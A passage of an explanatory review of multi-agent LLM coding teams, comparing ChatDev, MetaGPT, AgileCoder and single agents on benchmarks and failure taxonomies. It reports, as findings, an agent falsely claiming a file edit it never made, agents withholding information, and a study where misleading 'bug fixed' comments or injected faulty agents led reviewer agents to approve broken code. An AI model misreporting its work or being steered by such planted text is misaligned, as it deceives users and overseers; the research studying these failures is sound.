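Both frameworks follow the waterfall model. *AgileCoder* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with sprints, the short cycles that many human teams prefer. A product manager agent lists the tasks and the conditions the finished program must meet, and a scrum master, the role that looks after the process in such teams, comments on whether the plan is feasible. The agents choose some of the tasks for the first sprint, write and test that part of the program, and compare the result with the original list. They then either plan another sprint or finish.

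Within each sprint, the agents talk in pairs, as in ChatDev. A senior developer agent reviews the code in three passes. It first looks for empty functions and missing imports, then checks that the code covers the sprint's tasks, and finally checks the acceptance conditions and looks for remaining bugs.

AgileCoder also keeps a code dependency graph, in which each node is a file and an edge means that one file imports another. In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, a file that manages users depends on a file that defines a user. If the definition changes, the system has to test both files again, starting with the definition, but a change to the manager alone does not require retesting the definition. Ordinary code builds the graph from the import statements, so the system does not rely on a model to track which files belong together.

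When a program crashes, the graph also determines which files the developer agent sees. Nguyen and colleagues object that ChatDev and MetaGPT often put the entire program into the prompt, which becomes impossible once the program is longer than the model can read at once.

Their results include something missing from the 2024 ChatDev evaluation, the scores of the backbone models answering directly. The figures are pass@1 percentages:

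| Model and system | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 60.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with ChatDev | 61.79 | 74.80 |
| GPT-3.5 with MetaGPT | 62.80 | 74.73 |
| GPT-3.5 with AgileCoder | 70.53 | 80.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku with ChatDev | 76.83 | 70.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku with AgileCoder | 79.27 | 84.31 |

ChatDev improved GPT-3.5's HumanEval score by only 1.5 points, or about two tasks out of 164. On MBPP, it raised GPT-3.5's score by 22.6 points but lowered Claude 3 Haiku's by 9.4, so whether the team helps can depend on the model.

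AgileCoder did better than the model alone in all four comparisons, which is some of the best early evidence for a team. But its agents could run tests and revise their code, while the models alone only answered a prompt. The benchmarks also consist of short, self-contained tasks, for which a map of many files is of little use. Nguyen and colleagues report that AgileCoder also beat ChatDev and MetaGPT on larger projects, using their own collection, ProjectDev. As with MetaGPT and ChatDev, the winning system's developers ran the comparison themselves.

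ChatDev's developers no longer prescribe a single type of team. For research on teams, the main advantage of OpenBMB's ChatDev 2.0 is that researchers can change one agent or connection without needing a new framework. Donato and colleagues used it this way when they added an assessment agent to their Java-writing team.

### Do agents keep to their roles?

If a team is useful because its agents specialise, they should behave like different specialists. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, examined the agents playing ChatDev's chief executive and chief product officer, the pair that analyses the request. Across 500 software tasks, an agent overstepped its role at least once in ten turns in 46.4% of cases with the model Qwen2.5 7B and in 43.4% with Llama 3.1 8B.

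They also devised a score for how distinct the roles are. For each agent, a matrix *S* records how closely its messages resemble each role description, with every row scaled to add up to 1. If every agent's messages fit only its own role, *S* equals the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The role clarity score is

*C* = 1 / (1 + ‖*S* − *I*‖),

where ‖*S* − *I*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that two agents' messages fit both descriptions equally well. Every entry of *S* is then 0.5, every entry of *S* − *I* is 0.5 or −0.5, and ‖*S* − *I*‖ = √(4 × 0.25) = 1, so *C* = 0.5. The actual scores were 0.5328 for Qwen and 0.5007 for Llama. If the matrix covers just these two agents, the chief executive and the product officer were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

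Zhou and colleagues then trained both agents further on conversations in which the agents had kept to their roles, and added a penalty for unclear roles. Overstepping fell to 8.4% with Qwen and 0.2% with Llama. The same training without the penalty reduced it to 10.6% and 0.0%, so the example conversations account for nearly all of the reduction.

The programs improved much less than the agents' adherence to their roles. On SRDD, the quality score rose from 67.7% to 69.1% with Qwen and from 61.7% to 67.6% with Llama. Quality here is the average of completeness, executability and consistency, so these figures are not comparable with ChatDev's 0.3953. Multiplying the three scores instead gives a rise from 0.244 to 0.271 for Qwen and from 0.188 to 0.262 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues regard role confusion as a key cause of failure, but the Qwen result suggests that it often does little harm,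 at least between these two agents. They mostly decide what form the product should take, and the programmer can still write a working program after a muddled discussion.

### Personality and emotion

A role prompt can describe an agent's temperament as well as its job. In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) gave teams of a planner, an implementer and a reviewer high, low or neutral levels of conscientiousness, openness and extraversion, combined with emotions such as fear and happiness. All three agents had the same profile in 54 set-ups, and the profiles differed between agents in another 24. Four models attempted 282 programming problems and 377 code reviews with each set-up.

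The gap between the shares of programming problems solved with the best and worst of the 54 shared profiles ranged from 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points across the models. Comparing the highest and lowest of 54 scores exaggerates the effect, since some profiles will do well or badly on a particular sample by luck. No profile worked well for every model. Llama 8B did best with a neutral profile, Mistral 24B with a happy one and Qwen 32B with a sad one, and the average correlation between the models' profile rankings was only 0.049. For Qwen 32B, only one of the 54 profiles beat the profile the model had chosen to describe itself.

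The effect on the amount of work was more consistent. Fearful teams revised their programs in 76.7% of cases and happy teams in 58.7%. Fearful reviewers asked for changes to a program that already passed every test in 13.0% of cases, compared with 4.3% for happy reviewers. Highly conscientious teams used about 16,100 tokens per problem, while less conscientious ones used 12,300 and were slightly more likely to solve it. A stricter reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better code, and its requests for changes can risk breaking a correct program.

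Ding and colleagues found more support for specialisation when they gave the agents different profiles. The best mixed team beat the best uniform team in six of eight combinations of model and task, but by only 0.3% to 3.0%. They had built the mixed teams from the profiles that had done best in uniform teams, so a different team might win on a new set of problems.

### Checking for uncertainty

ChatDev's later agents normally accept what the earlier ones decided, including their mistakes. *UA-ChatDev* (Ogunsusi, Qian and Dong, 2026) adds a check between subtasks. (This is Lijun Qian, who did not work on the original ChatDev.) The system estimates how uncertain the model was about its response. If the estimate exceeds a threshold for that subtask, the system searches the web and adds the results to the prompt before the team continues. The threshold is set so that 90% of earlier successful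 responses fell below it, so roughly one successful response in ten would trigger a search anyway.

The estimate uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens it writes. For a response of *n* tokens with log-probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the formulas are

*z*ₖ = exp(*p*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ⱼ) and *u* = −log((*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n*).

If the sum in the first formula covers the *n* tokens of the response, as the notation suggests, the *z* values always add to 1. Their average is then 1/*n*, so *u* is log *n*, which depends only on the length of the response. The software may instead sum over the alternative tokens at each position, which would make *u* a measure of confidence.

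UA-ChatDev scored 0.596 for quality on SRDD with the model Gemma 2 and 0.649 with Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 0.395 for ChatDev. But the ChatDev figure comes from the 2024 evaluation with GPT-3.5, so the comparison mixes the effect of the check with the effect of a different model. The consistency scores are also on different scales. They are around 0.80 for ChatDev in 2024, 0.93 for UA-ChatDev and between 0.32 and 0.39 in the study by Zhou and colleagues, although all three used the same collection of requests.

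Ogunsusi and colleagues also ran their system without the uncertainty check, which allows a fairer comparison. Without it, quality was 0.557 with Gemma 2 and 0.578 with Qwen2.5-Coder, so the check added 0.039 and 0.071 respectively. Most of the gain came from a rise in the share of programs that ran, from 79.4% to 84.0% with Gemma 2 and from 77.9% to 85.9% with Qwen2.5-Coder. The full system used about 35,700 tokens per program with Gemma 2 and 40,500 with Qwen2.5-Coder.

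A web search can supply information that another copy of the same model cannot, such as the current name of a function in an outside library. The improvement is therefore plausible even if the uncertainty estimate is crude. However, both versions compared were teams, and a single agent could use the same check and search tool.

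## The case for a single agent

In June 2025 Walden Yan, co-founder and chief product officer of Cognition, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Cognition makes Devin, a commercial coding agent. Yan wrote that, as of 2025, "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems", because too little information passes between the agents.

### What gets lost between agents

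*Cognition / Devin*, an online summary of the essay, sets out two principles. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work, since an agent that sees only a summary or a single message may misread its task. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, which cause trouble when they conflict.

Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigned the background makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the agent assigned the bird makes one that moves nothing like the original. Giving both agents the full request makes such misunderstandings less likely, but they can still choose clashing art styles because neither sees the other's work. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a conversation with Yan, compares the problem to a game of telephone.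 Hong and colleagues had used the same comparison to argue for replacing chat with documents, whereas Yan argues for using fewer agents.

ChatDev avoids the Flappy Bird problem because its agents work in sequence and only the programmer writes code. But it still loses details between phases, such as the recommendation to use Pygame. Suppose 20 details matter and each hand-over has a 95% chance of preserving each one. After four hand-overs, about 81% (0.95⁴) remain, so the programmer is missing about four of the 20. Resending the original request at every step restores what the user wrote, but not what the agents decided among themselves.

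Yan also gives an example from coding tools of 2024, in which a large model often described a change to the code and a smaller, cheaper one made it. The small model would misread descriptions that were even slightly ambiguous and make the wrong edit. Developers now more often have one model decide on the edit and make it.

Yan therefore recommends a single agent that keeps the whole record. For jobs too long for that, he suggests a separate model that condenses the record into its key decisions. This hand-over can also lose details, as ChatDev's summaries do, so his argument is strongest for programs that fit into one conversation.

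Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes similar problems in *Building multi-agent systems*. Some developers built separate agents for planning, execution and review, then found that these lost context at each hand-over and used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. *Building agents* (2026) adds that stronger models need less of this structure. It reports that in several companies, a single agent that loaded specialised instructions only when needed frequently did better work than a team of subagents, often faster and at lower cost. These agents did business tasks such as customer service, and the article gives no scores, so it is only indirect evidence about software teams. It also recommends subagents when a single agent's record grows so long that its work suffers, or when several tasks can run in parallel.

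The drawback of keeping everything in one record is that irrelevant details distract the agent, which is partly why Qian and colleagues shortened ChatDev's memory. Whether a single agent does better therefore depends on whether missing details do more harm than irrelevant ones, which experiments would need to test.

### The E2EDev benchmark

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with several at writing complete programs from detailed requirements. The tasks are based on 46 small web applications from GitHub, such as calculators and simple games. Agents running on GPT-4o read the source code and drafted requirements and tests. People then corrected about 20% of the requirements and nearly half of the tests. The final set has 244 requirements and 703 tests, which a program runs in a web browser by acting as a user would.

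One project is a piano on a web page. Its first requirement is that clicking a key plays the matching sound file and highlights the key for 150 milliseconds. The test opens the page, finds the key by a hidden label, "piano-key-a", clicks it and checks that the highlight appears and then disappears. The step that should check the sound contains only the placeholder "pass", which ChatDev's programmer also left in unfinished functions, so the test could pass even if the piano made no sound.

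The main measure is requirement accuracy, the share of requirements for which a program passes every test. Liu and colleagues compared six methods. One was the plain model, which answered a single prompt, and another was the single-agent system GPT-Engineer. The other four were the multi-agent frameworks Self-Collaboration, MapCoder, ChatDev and MetaGPT. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the backbone, the results were:

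| Method | Requirement accuracy | Tests passed | Cost per project | Time | Cost per requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 48.69% | 63.08% | $0.015 | 53 s | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-Engineer | 53.75% | 69.41% | $0.016 | 59 s | 0.6 cents |
| Self-Collaboration | 49.01% | 61.50% | $0.014 | 75 s | 0.5 cents |
| MapCoder | 49.61% | 65.65% | $0.099 | 129 s | 3.8 cents |
| ChatDev | 44.73% | 58.09% | $0.174 | 335 s | 7.3 cents |
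| MetaGPT | 5.39% | 10.66% | $0.090 | 366 s | 31.5 cents |

The last column can be calculated from the others. A project has an average of 244 / 46, or about 5.3, requirements. The plain model meets 48.69% of them, or 2.58, so each requirement met costs $0.015 / 2.58, or about 0.6 cents. ChatDev meets 2.37 for $0.174, or about 7 cents each.

ChatDev's accuracy is four percentage points below the plain model's, or about ten requirements out of 244. A different set of 46 projects could reverse that gap. ChatDev also costs nearly twelve times as much per project, but that is still only 17 cents, which many users would gladly pay if its programs were better. Its accuracy therefore counts against it more than its cost does.

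Input tokens account for 69% of the cost of running ChatDev with GPT-4o. The agents exchanged an average of 15.7 messages per project, which used about 53,900 input tokens and about 6,000 output tokens. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each project cost $0.195, which matches the figure Liu and colleagues report.

### Where the teams did better

The ranking changes with the backbone model. These are the requirement accuracies for all six, in percent:

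| Backbone | Plain model | GPT-Engineer | Self-Collaboration | MapCoder | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.69 | 53.75 | 49.01 | 49.61 | 44.73 | 5.39 |
| GPT-4o | 45.95 | 50.83 | 46.83 | 47.70 | 42.71 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.82 | 42.13 | 37.90 | 41.30 | 33.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-Max | 43.33 | 49.61 | 42.30 | 48.83 | 43.93 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-70B | 35.75 | 42.08 | 42.61 | 40.59 | 43.15 | 0.00 |
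| Qwen-7B | 22.37 | 24.03 | 20.65 | 11.90 | 10.96 | 0.00 |

GPT-Engineer came first with four of the six models. ChatDev came first with Qwen-70B, meeting 7.4 percentage points more of the requirements than the model alone. But it beat GPT-Engineer by only 1.1 points, or about three requirements, and cost roughly ten times as much. GPT-Engineer's programs also passed slightly more of the individual tests.

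ChatDev halved the accuracy of the weakest model, Qwen-7B. Liu and colleagues explain that a weak model may not meet the added demands of teamwork, such as following a role and keeping track of the conversation. The strongest models may gain little because they can already plan a small program. A team might help most with models in between, such as Qwen-70B, but six models are too few to establish this. GPT-4o-mini also does not fit the pattern, since its score without ChatDev was close to GPT-4o's and ChatDev lowered it by almost 12 points.

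Four specialists examined 360 of the generated projects, ten for each combination of model and method. They classified the faults as inconsistent code, missing requirements, misread requirements or wrong details.

ChatDev and the plain model left out the most requirements. Liu and colleagues blame ChatDev's omissions on a hand-over between agents. One agent analyses the requirements, but the programmer receives only general guidance from the chief executive and never sees the detailed requirements. Yan warned about this kind of loss.

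It can't be the whole explanation, because the plain model had the full list of requirements in its prompt and still left out many of them. Liu and colleagues also write that ChatDev repeatedly puts the original requirements back into the conversation, which seems to contradict their account of the programmer. Both can be true if the programmer sees the user's original text but not another agent's analysis of it. In that case, ChatDev's programmer and the plain model both lacked a worked-out list of what to build. GPT-Engineer, which prompts the model to think step by step, produces something like this list without a second agent.

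The teams misread requirements less often than the plain model. They first identified the main parts of the program, such as the page layout and the code behind the buttons, which gave the programmer a structure to follow. This advantage comes from planning before coding, and a single agent could also write a plan and refer to it while coding.

The plain model made the fewest mistakes of detail, and its code was generally consistent. Self-Collaboration made the most such mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that requirements about error handling and the appearance of the page faded as they passed between agents that concentrated on the main features. They also found that MapCoder, which gives the programmer earlier projects as examples, often supplied ones that had little in common with the new program beyond being web applications, and the extra text made the code less consistent.

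### MetaGPT's near-zero scores

MetaGPT met none of the requirements with four of the six models. Hong and colleagues had reported that it solved 85.9% of the HumanEval problems with GPT-4, but it solved only about 50% when Liu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Such a large drop with a newer model suggests that the software version or the settings also mattered.

MetaGPT's design is part of the problem. Inconsistent code, including missing files and syntax errors, accounted for 44% of its failures. In more than 40% of those cases, the engineer agent had ignored the architect agent's file structure. The engineer's prompt also contained more than ten times as much text about using tools as about writing code.

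But the benchmark also suits MetaGPT badly. MetaGPT's product manager agent tends to shorten the requirements when it rewrites them. E2EDev's tests rely on exact hidden labels, so a working piano app would fail if the rewriting dropped "piano-key-a". MetaGPT's HumanEval results hint at this problem. Nearly 30% of its answers had the wrong function name, which would make them fail even if the code inside the functions was correct, and would account for more than half of its failures.

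MetaGPT's low scores reveal a weakness, because a client who specifies exact names may have other software that depends on them. But the scores don't show that its programs would be useless to a person clicking through them. Adding the missing labels to the finished programs and rerunning the tests would show how much of the problem is due to the labels. Until someone does this, the comparison with ChatDev and MapCoder is better evidence about teams than the comparison with MetaGPT.

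### Comparisons with equal budgets

A team usually has more than extra agents. It may also read more text, make more attempts or run its code, any of which could improve the result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss a theorem by Ao and colleagues about this problem. If two systems differ both in their organisation and in the information available to them, the difference in their scores cannot reveal how much each contributed. In the simplest case,

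difference in score = effect of organisation + effect of information,

which is one equation with two unknowns. AgileCoder's results have this weakness, since only its agents could run tests.

A fair comparison would therefore give the single agent and the team the same model, tools, information and total budget. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no published study of language-model teams that met Ao and colleagues' conditions. The closest result they cite is from Xu and colleagues (2026), who gave single agents the same tools and retrieved text as the teams. The single agents often did as well as the teams or better, at much lower cost.

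Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a controlled experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They compared five arrangements of the work, with the same tools, prompts and limit on the length of each answer. Some arrangements made more calls to the model than others, so the total budgets differed. No two arrangements differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Forecasting also involves no code, so the experiment is more useful as a model for future studies than as evidence about programming.

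E2EDev does not equalise the budgets either, but there the teams have the larger ones. For the cost of one ChatDev project with GPT-4o, a user could have run the plain model 12 times or GPT-Engineer almost ten times. ChatDev still met fewer requirements than either, so giving the single agent an equal budget would be unlikely to reverse the result. It might widen the gap if the user had a good way to choose among the attempts.

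"Equal" can also mean equal in total tokens or equal in money. GPT-4o's output tokens cost four times as much as its input tokens. ChatDev's agents use mostly input tokens, so a limit on total tokens would restrict them relatively more than a limit on money. An experiment should report both.

The single agents in E2EDev's main comparison are also dated. GPT-Engineer works in one pass, without the testing and repair that current coding agents do. Liu and colleagues tested two current agents, OpenHands and SWE-Agent, only as reference systems, because they were built for a different kind of task. The main results therefore show that ChatDev's conversations add little to a model that writes everything at once, but not how a team compares with a single agent that tests its own work.

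### How far single agents have come

The work was originally divided among agents because models could not reliably write a whole program at once. Models have since improved greatly. One measure of the improvement is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

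METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as the tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time *t*, one can write the agent's probability of success as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*))),

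where *b* determines how steeply the curve falls and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* = *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* = 1/2.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A skilled programmer could probably write most programs as short as ChatDev's original ones in well under 27 hours, so length alone is no longer a reason to divide such programs among several agents.

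The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

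A tenfold increase in task length does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR-style time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, so they are not METR's own measurements. The criticism matters less for a small game with clear rules, which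 resembles a benchmark task, than for a large system with vague requirements.

Better models also strengthen the members of a team, so their progress does not by itself favour a single agent. But they leave fewer errors for a second agent to correct. In the earlier example of a program with 20 functions, the reviewer raised the share of faultless programs from 36% to 60%. With a model that gets each function right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, the same reviewer would raise that share only from 98% to 99%. In a program with 1,000 functions, however, the reviewer would raise it from 37% to 61%. Stronger models would therefore make a reviewer unnecessary for small programs but still useful for large ones.

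Yan has also changed his position. On April 22, 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. Cognition's blog describes these as systems "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the code, though others may advise it. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists an agent that reviews code, a cheap model that consults a stronger one on hard problems, and a main agent that delegates work to others. The reviewer resembles ChatDev's, and it avoids the Flappy Bird problem because it doesn't write a competing part of the program.

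## How often the programs work, and why they fail

The best-known figure for ChatDev is that 86.66% of its 2023 programs "executed flawlessly". This covers only whether the programs ran, but users mainly want to know whether they do their job. Qian and colleagues acknowledged that judging this for such varied programs would take many experts from different fields.

The reported share of programs that started, 86.66%, does not match any whole number out of the 70 requests in the experiment. It is close to 13 in 15, and the reported failure rate, 13.33%, is close to 2 in 15, so the number of programs was probably a multiple of 15. If it was 60, then 52 programs started, eight did not, and ten are missing from the count. The share for all 70 would be 74% if none of those ten started and 89% if all of them did. Qian and colleagues may instead have averaged three runs of every request, because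 182 out of 210 gives 86.67%. The figure is reasonable evidence that most of the programs started, but not of the exact share.

Half of the failures happened because the code was too long for the model to write in full, and the other half because an outside package was missing or had the wrong version.

### From running to correct

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether ChatDev's programs were correct. They wrote a set of 30 tasks, called ProgramDev, which ask for programs such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Sudoku. They chose fairly easy problems with plenty of solutions online. ChatDev with GPT-4o solved ten of them (33.3%).

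This result and the 86.66% come from different tasks and models, so the gap between them does not measure how many running programs were wrong. Still, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran in the 2024 evaluation, and GPT-4o is stronger than the GPT-3.5 used in the earlier experiments, so many of the failed ProgramDev programs probably ran but did the wrong thing.

The first version of the Berkeley paper gave ChatDev's score as 25%, or eight of 32 tasks, which differed slightly from those in the later one. ChatDev did not improve between the two versions of the paper. With so few tasks, the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for ten successes out of 30 is about 19% to 51%.

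In the experiment with 32 tasks, ChatDev also solved 89.6% of HumanEval's 164 problems, each of which asks for a single function. Its agents could usually write a correct function, but much less often a correct program made of many functions. Manus, a commercial agent, solved 60% of the ProgramDev tasks, so systems of the time could solve most of them. Its makers do not disclose which model it uses, so its higher score could come from a better model, a better arrangement of agents or both. Judging what ChatDev's team of agents contributed would require the score of GPT-4o working alone on the same tasks.

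### Fourteen kinds of failure

To find out why agent teams fail, Cemri and colleagues studied traces, the complete logs of what the agents wrote and did. They began with more than 150 traces from five frameworks, described each fault they saw without using preset categories, and then grouped similar faults.

Three annotators tested the categories by labelling the same traces independently. Their agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa,

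*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, if they agree on 94% of labels and chance would produce 50%, *κ* is 0.88. On the first five traces, *κ* was only 0.24. The annotators rewrote the definitions and reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The average of those two rounds is 0.88, the figure that Cemri and colleagues report.

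The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model labeled most of them. When checked against human labels, the model found 77% of the failures, and about one in six of its own labels was wrong. The shares below are therefore less certain than the agreement of 0.88 suggests. They are shares of all recorded failures, and one run can contain several.

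| Group | Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the work is complete | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
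| | Not asking for missing information | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking only partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

One failure in the first group occurred in HyperAgent, a framework for repairing existing software. While working on a fault in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, the planner agent wrote the same plan twice and finally decided to wait for the user's reply. In ChatDev, agents fail to recognise completion when they have agreed on something but neither sends the end marker. This often only wastes messages. Very few failures come from agents disobeying their roles, which fits the earlier finding that ChatDev's chief executive and product officer could confuse their roles without much harm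 to the program.

Misalignment means that agents do not pass on or use what they know. HyperAgent's navigator, which searches the code for the planner, once worked out the cause of a fault and how to fix it, but told the planner only where to find the relevant code. The planner then had to look for a solution again. In another run, the planner thanked an agent for running the tests, even though the agent had said its output was just an example.

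In the verification group, an agent may stop before the work is done or approve something wrong. HyperAgent's editor reported a file change that it had not made. Another agent's test then failed, which exposed the missing change.

Only three of the seven frameworks, ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent, were built mainly for software. The others had tasks such as solving mathematics problems or operating simulated everyday apps. The shares therefore describe agent teams in general and could be quite different for software alone.

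### Why a tester approves a wrong program

The simplest reason the programs fail is that the tester checks too little. In one ChatDev run to write a chess game, the agent responsible for checking the game only made sure that the code compiled. It did not play the game or compare it with the rules of chess. The game accepted badly formed moves and was unplayable.

MetaGPT's agents wrote tests for their chess game, but the tests were weak. Five of them each put a piece on the board, make a legal move and check that the program accepts it. A program that accepted every move, legal or not, would pass all five. The printed code for the pieces has rules only for pawns, followed by a comment to add the others.

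A tester can also share the programmer's misunderstanding, since both usually run on the same model and read the same request. For example, if both misinterpret the rules of a five-in-a-row game as excluding diagonal lines, the tester will not check whether the program counts them.

An agent may accept faulty code because a comment describes it as correct. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The function returned "False" where it should have returned "True", and a second agent caught the error. When the same faulty line carried a comment saying that the bug had been corrected, the agent approved it. Such comments could mislead all six systems in the study. This could also happen without sabotage, because a programmer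 agent may leave the same kind of comment after failing to fix a bug.

Even a fairly good tester approves many wrong programs when most of the programs it receives are wrong. If ten out of 30 programs are correct, and the tester approves all ten but also half of the other 20, then half of the programs it approves are wrong.

Verification failures also appear in runs that succeed. Cemri and colleagues found incorrect checking in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones, which probably means two of ten successful runs and five of 20 failed ones. They describe agents' failure to recognise that a task is complete as one of the more "fatal" kinds, and found it in 10% of the failed runs and none of the successful ones. On those counts, that is two runs out of 20 against none out of ten, far too few to show whether this failure is more often fatal.

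### Teams with a deliberately faulty agent

To test how much damage one bad agent can do, Huang and colleagues introduced errors in two ways, without warning the other agents. One method rewrote an agent's role prompt so that it would make mistakes that were hard to notice. The other changed the agent's messages directly, by default putting errors into 20% of the lines.

The experiments covered six frameworks and four kinds of task, all scored from 0 to 100. The average loss depended on how the agents were connected:

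| Structure | Frameworks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a higher agent compares or directs the others' work | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 points |
| Flat: agents talk to one another as equals | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5 points |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-Collaboration | 23.7 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to a senior agent that sees several answers to the same problem, so one bad answer does less damage. They tested only two frameworks for each team structure, so other differences could also explain the result. They describe ChatDev as linear but did not test it, while Cemri and colleagues classify it as hierarchical. ChatDev's phases run in sequence, but two agents talk back and forth within each phase, so the results for linear and hierarchical teams may not apply to it.

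Scores fell most on code, by an average of 22.6 points on HumanEval, compared with 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can make a function fail, whereas a slightly odd word rarely ruins a translation. The teams coped better with syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, than with valid code that did the wrong thing, such as a loop that started at 1 instead of 0. Syntax errors hardly affected Self-Collaboration because it ran the code through an outside tool.

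Sometimes an added error helped. In one CAMEL conversation, the code for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake when the researchers added another. The second agent noticed the added mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both.

Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. They told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In Self-Collaboration, a faulty programmer had reduced the HumanEval score from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two defences together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

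The same experiment gives much less support for inspectors when no agent is faulty. The defences then raised the score only from 76.2% to 76.8%, or about one problem out of 164. The model could evidently recognise errors that it would not normally make, but it rarely corrected the ones it made by itself, which are most of the errors in a real team of agents.

### Repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tried to fix ChatDev without changing its model. The chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the constraints, so they let only the senior agent in a conversation end it. They also rewrote the other role prompts, instructing the tester, for example, to look for special cases and not to settle for superficial ones.

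The second repair replaced the fixed sequence of steps with a loop. The program could go back for more changes until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment. A limit on the number of rounds kept the loop from running forever.

| Version of ChatDev | ProgramDev, earlier set | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
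| New order of work | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The new prompts gave the chief executive the last word and also changed the tester's instructions, so their effects cannot be separated, although the gain of 9.4 percentage points is sometimes credited to the first change alone. The gain is also only three tasks, from eight to 11 out of 32. Even if the new prompts spoiled no program that had worked before, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, as with three coin tosses. The second repair solved five more tasks than the original, which is somewhat better evidence because the chance is one in 16 on the same assumption.

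After the better of the two repairs, 19 of the 32 tasks still failed, though both repairs may well help. The new loop also relies on the chief technology officer agent, which can miss faults just as the tester can, to recognise when the program is finished. Huang and colleagues found that extra conversation did not solve hard problems. When they added errors to CAMEL, conversations that ended in wrong code averaged 11.6 rounds, compared with 8.9 for those that ended in correct code.

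### Is the organisation or the model at fault?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how a team is organised rather than the limits of its individual agents. They compare agent teams to human organisations, in which capable people can still cause a disaster if the structure is bad. They conjecture that better models alone will not remove all 14 kinds of failure.

The repairs support part of the argument, because the score rose while the model stayed the same, but they do not show that organisation matters more than the model. The classification cannot show this either. An early version of the study left out faults such as repeated text because a single call to a model can also produce them, so the list is weighted towards faults that involve teamwork. However, the "system design" category includes disobeying the task's requirements, which a model working alone can also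 do.

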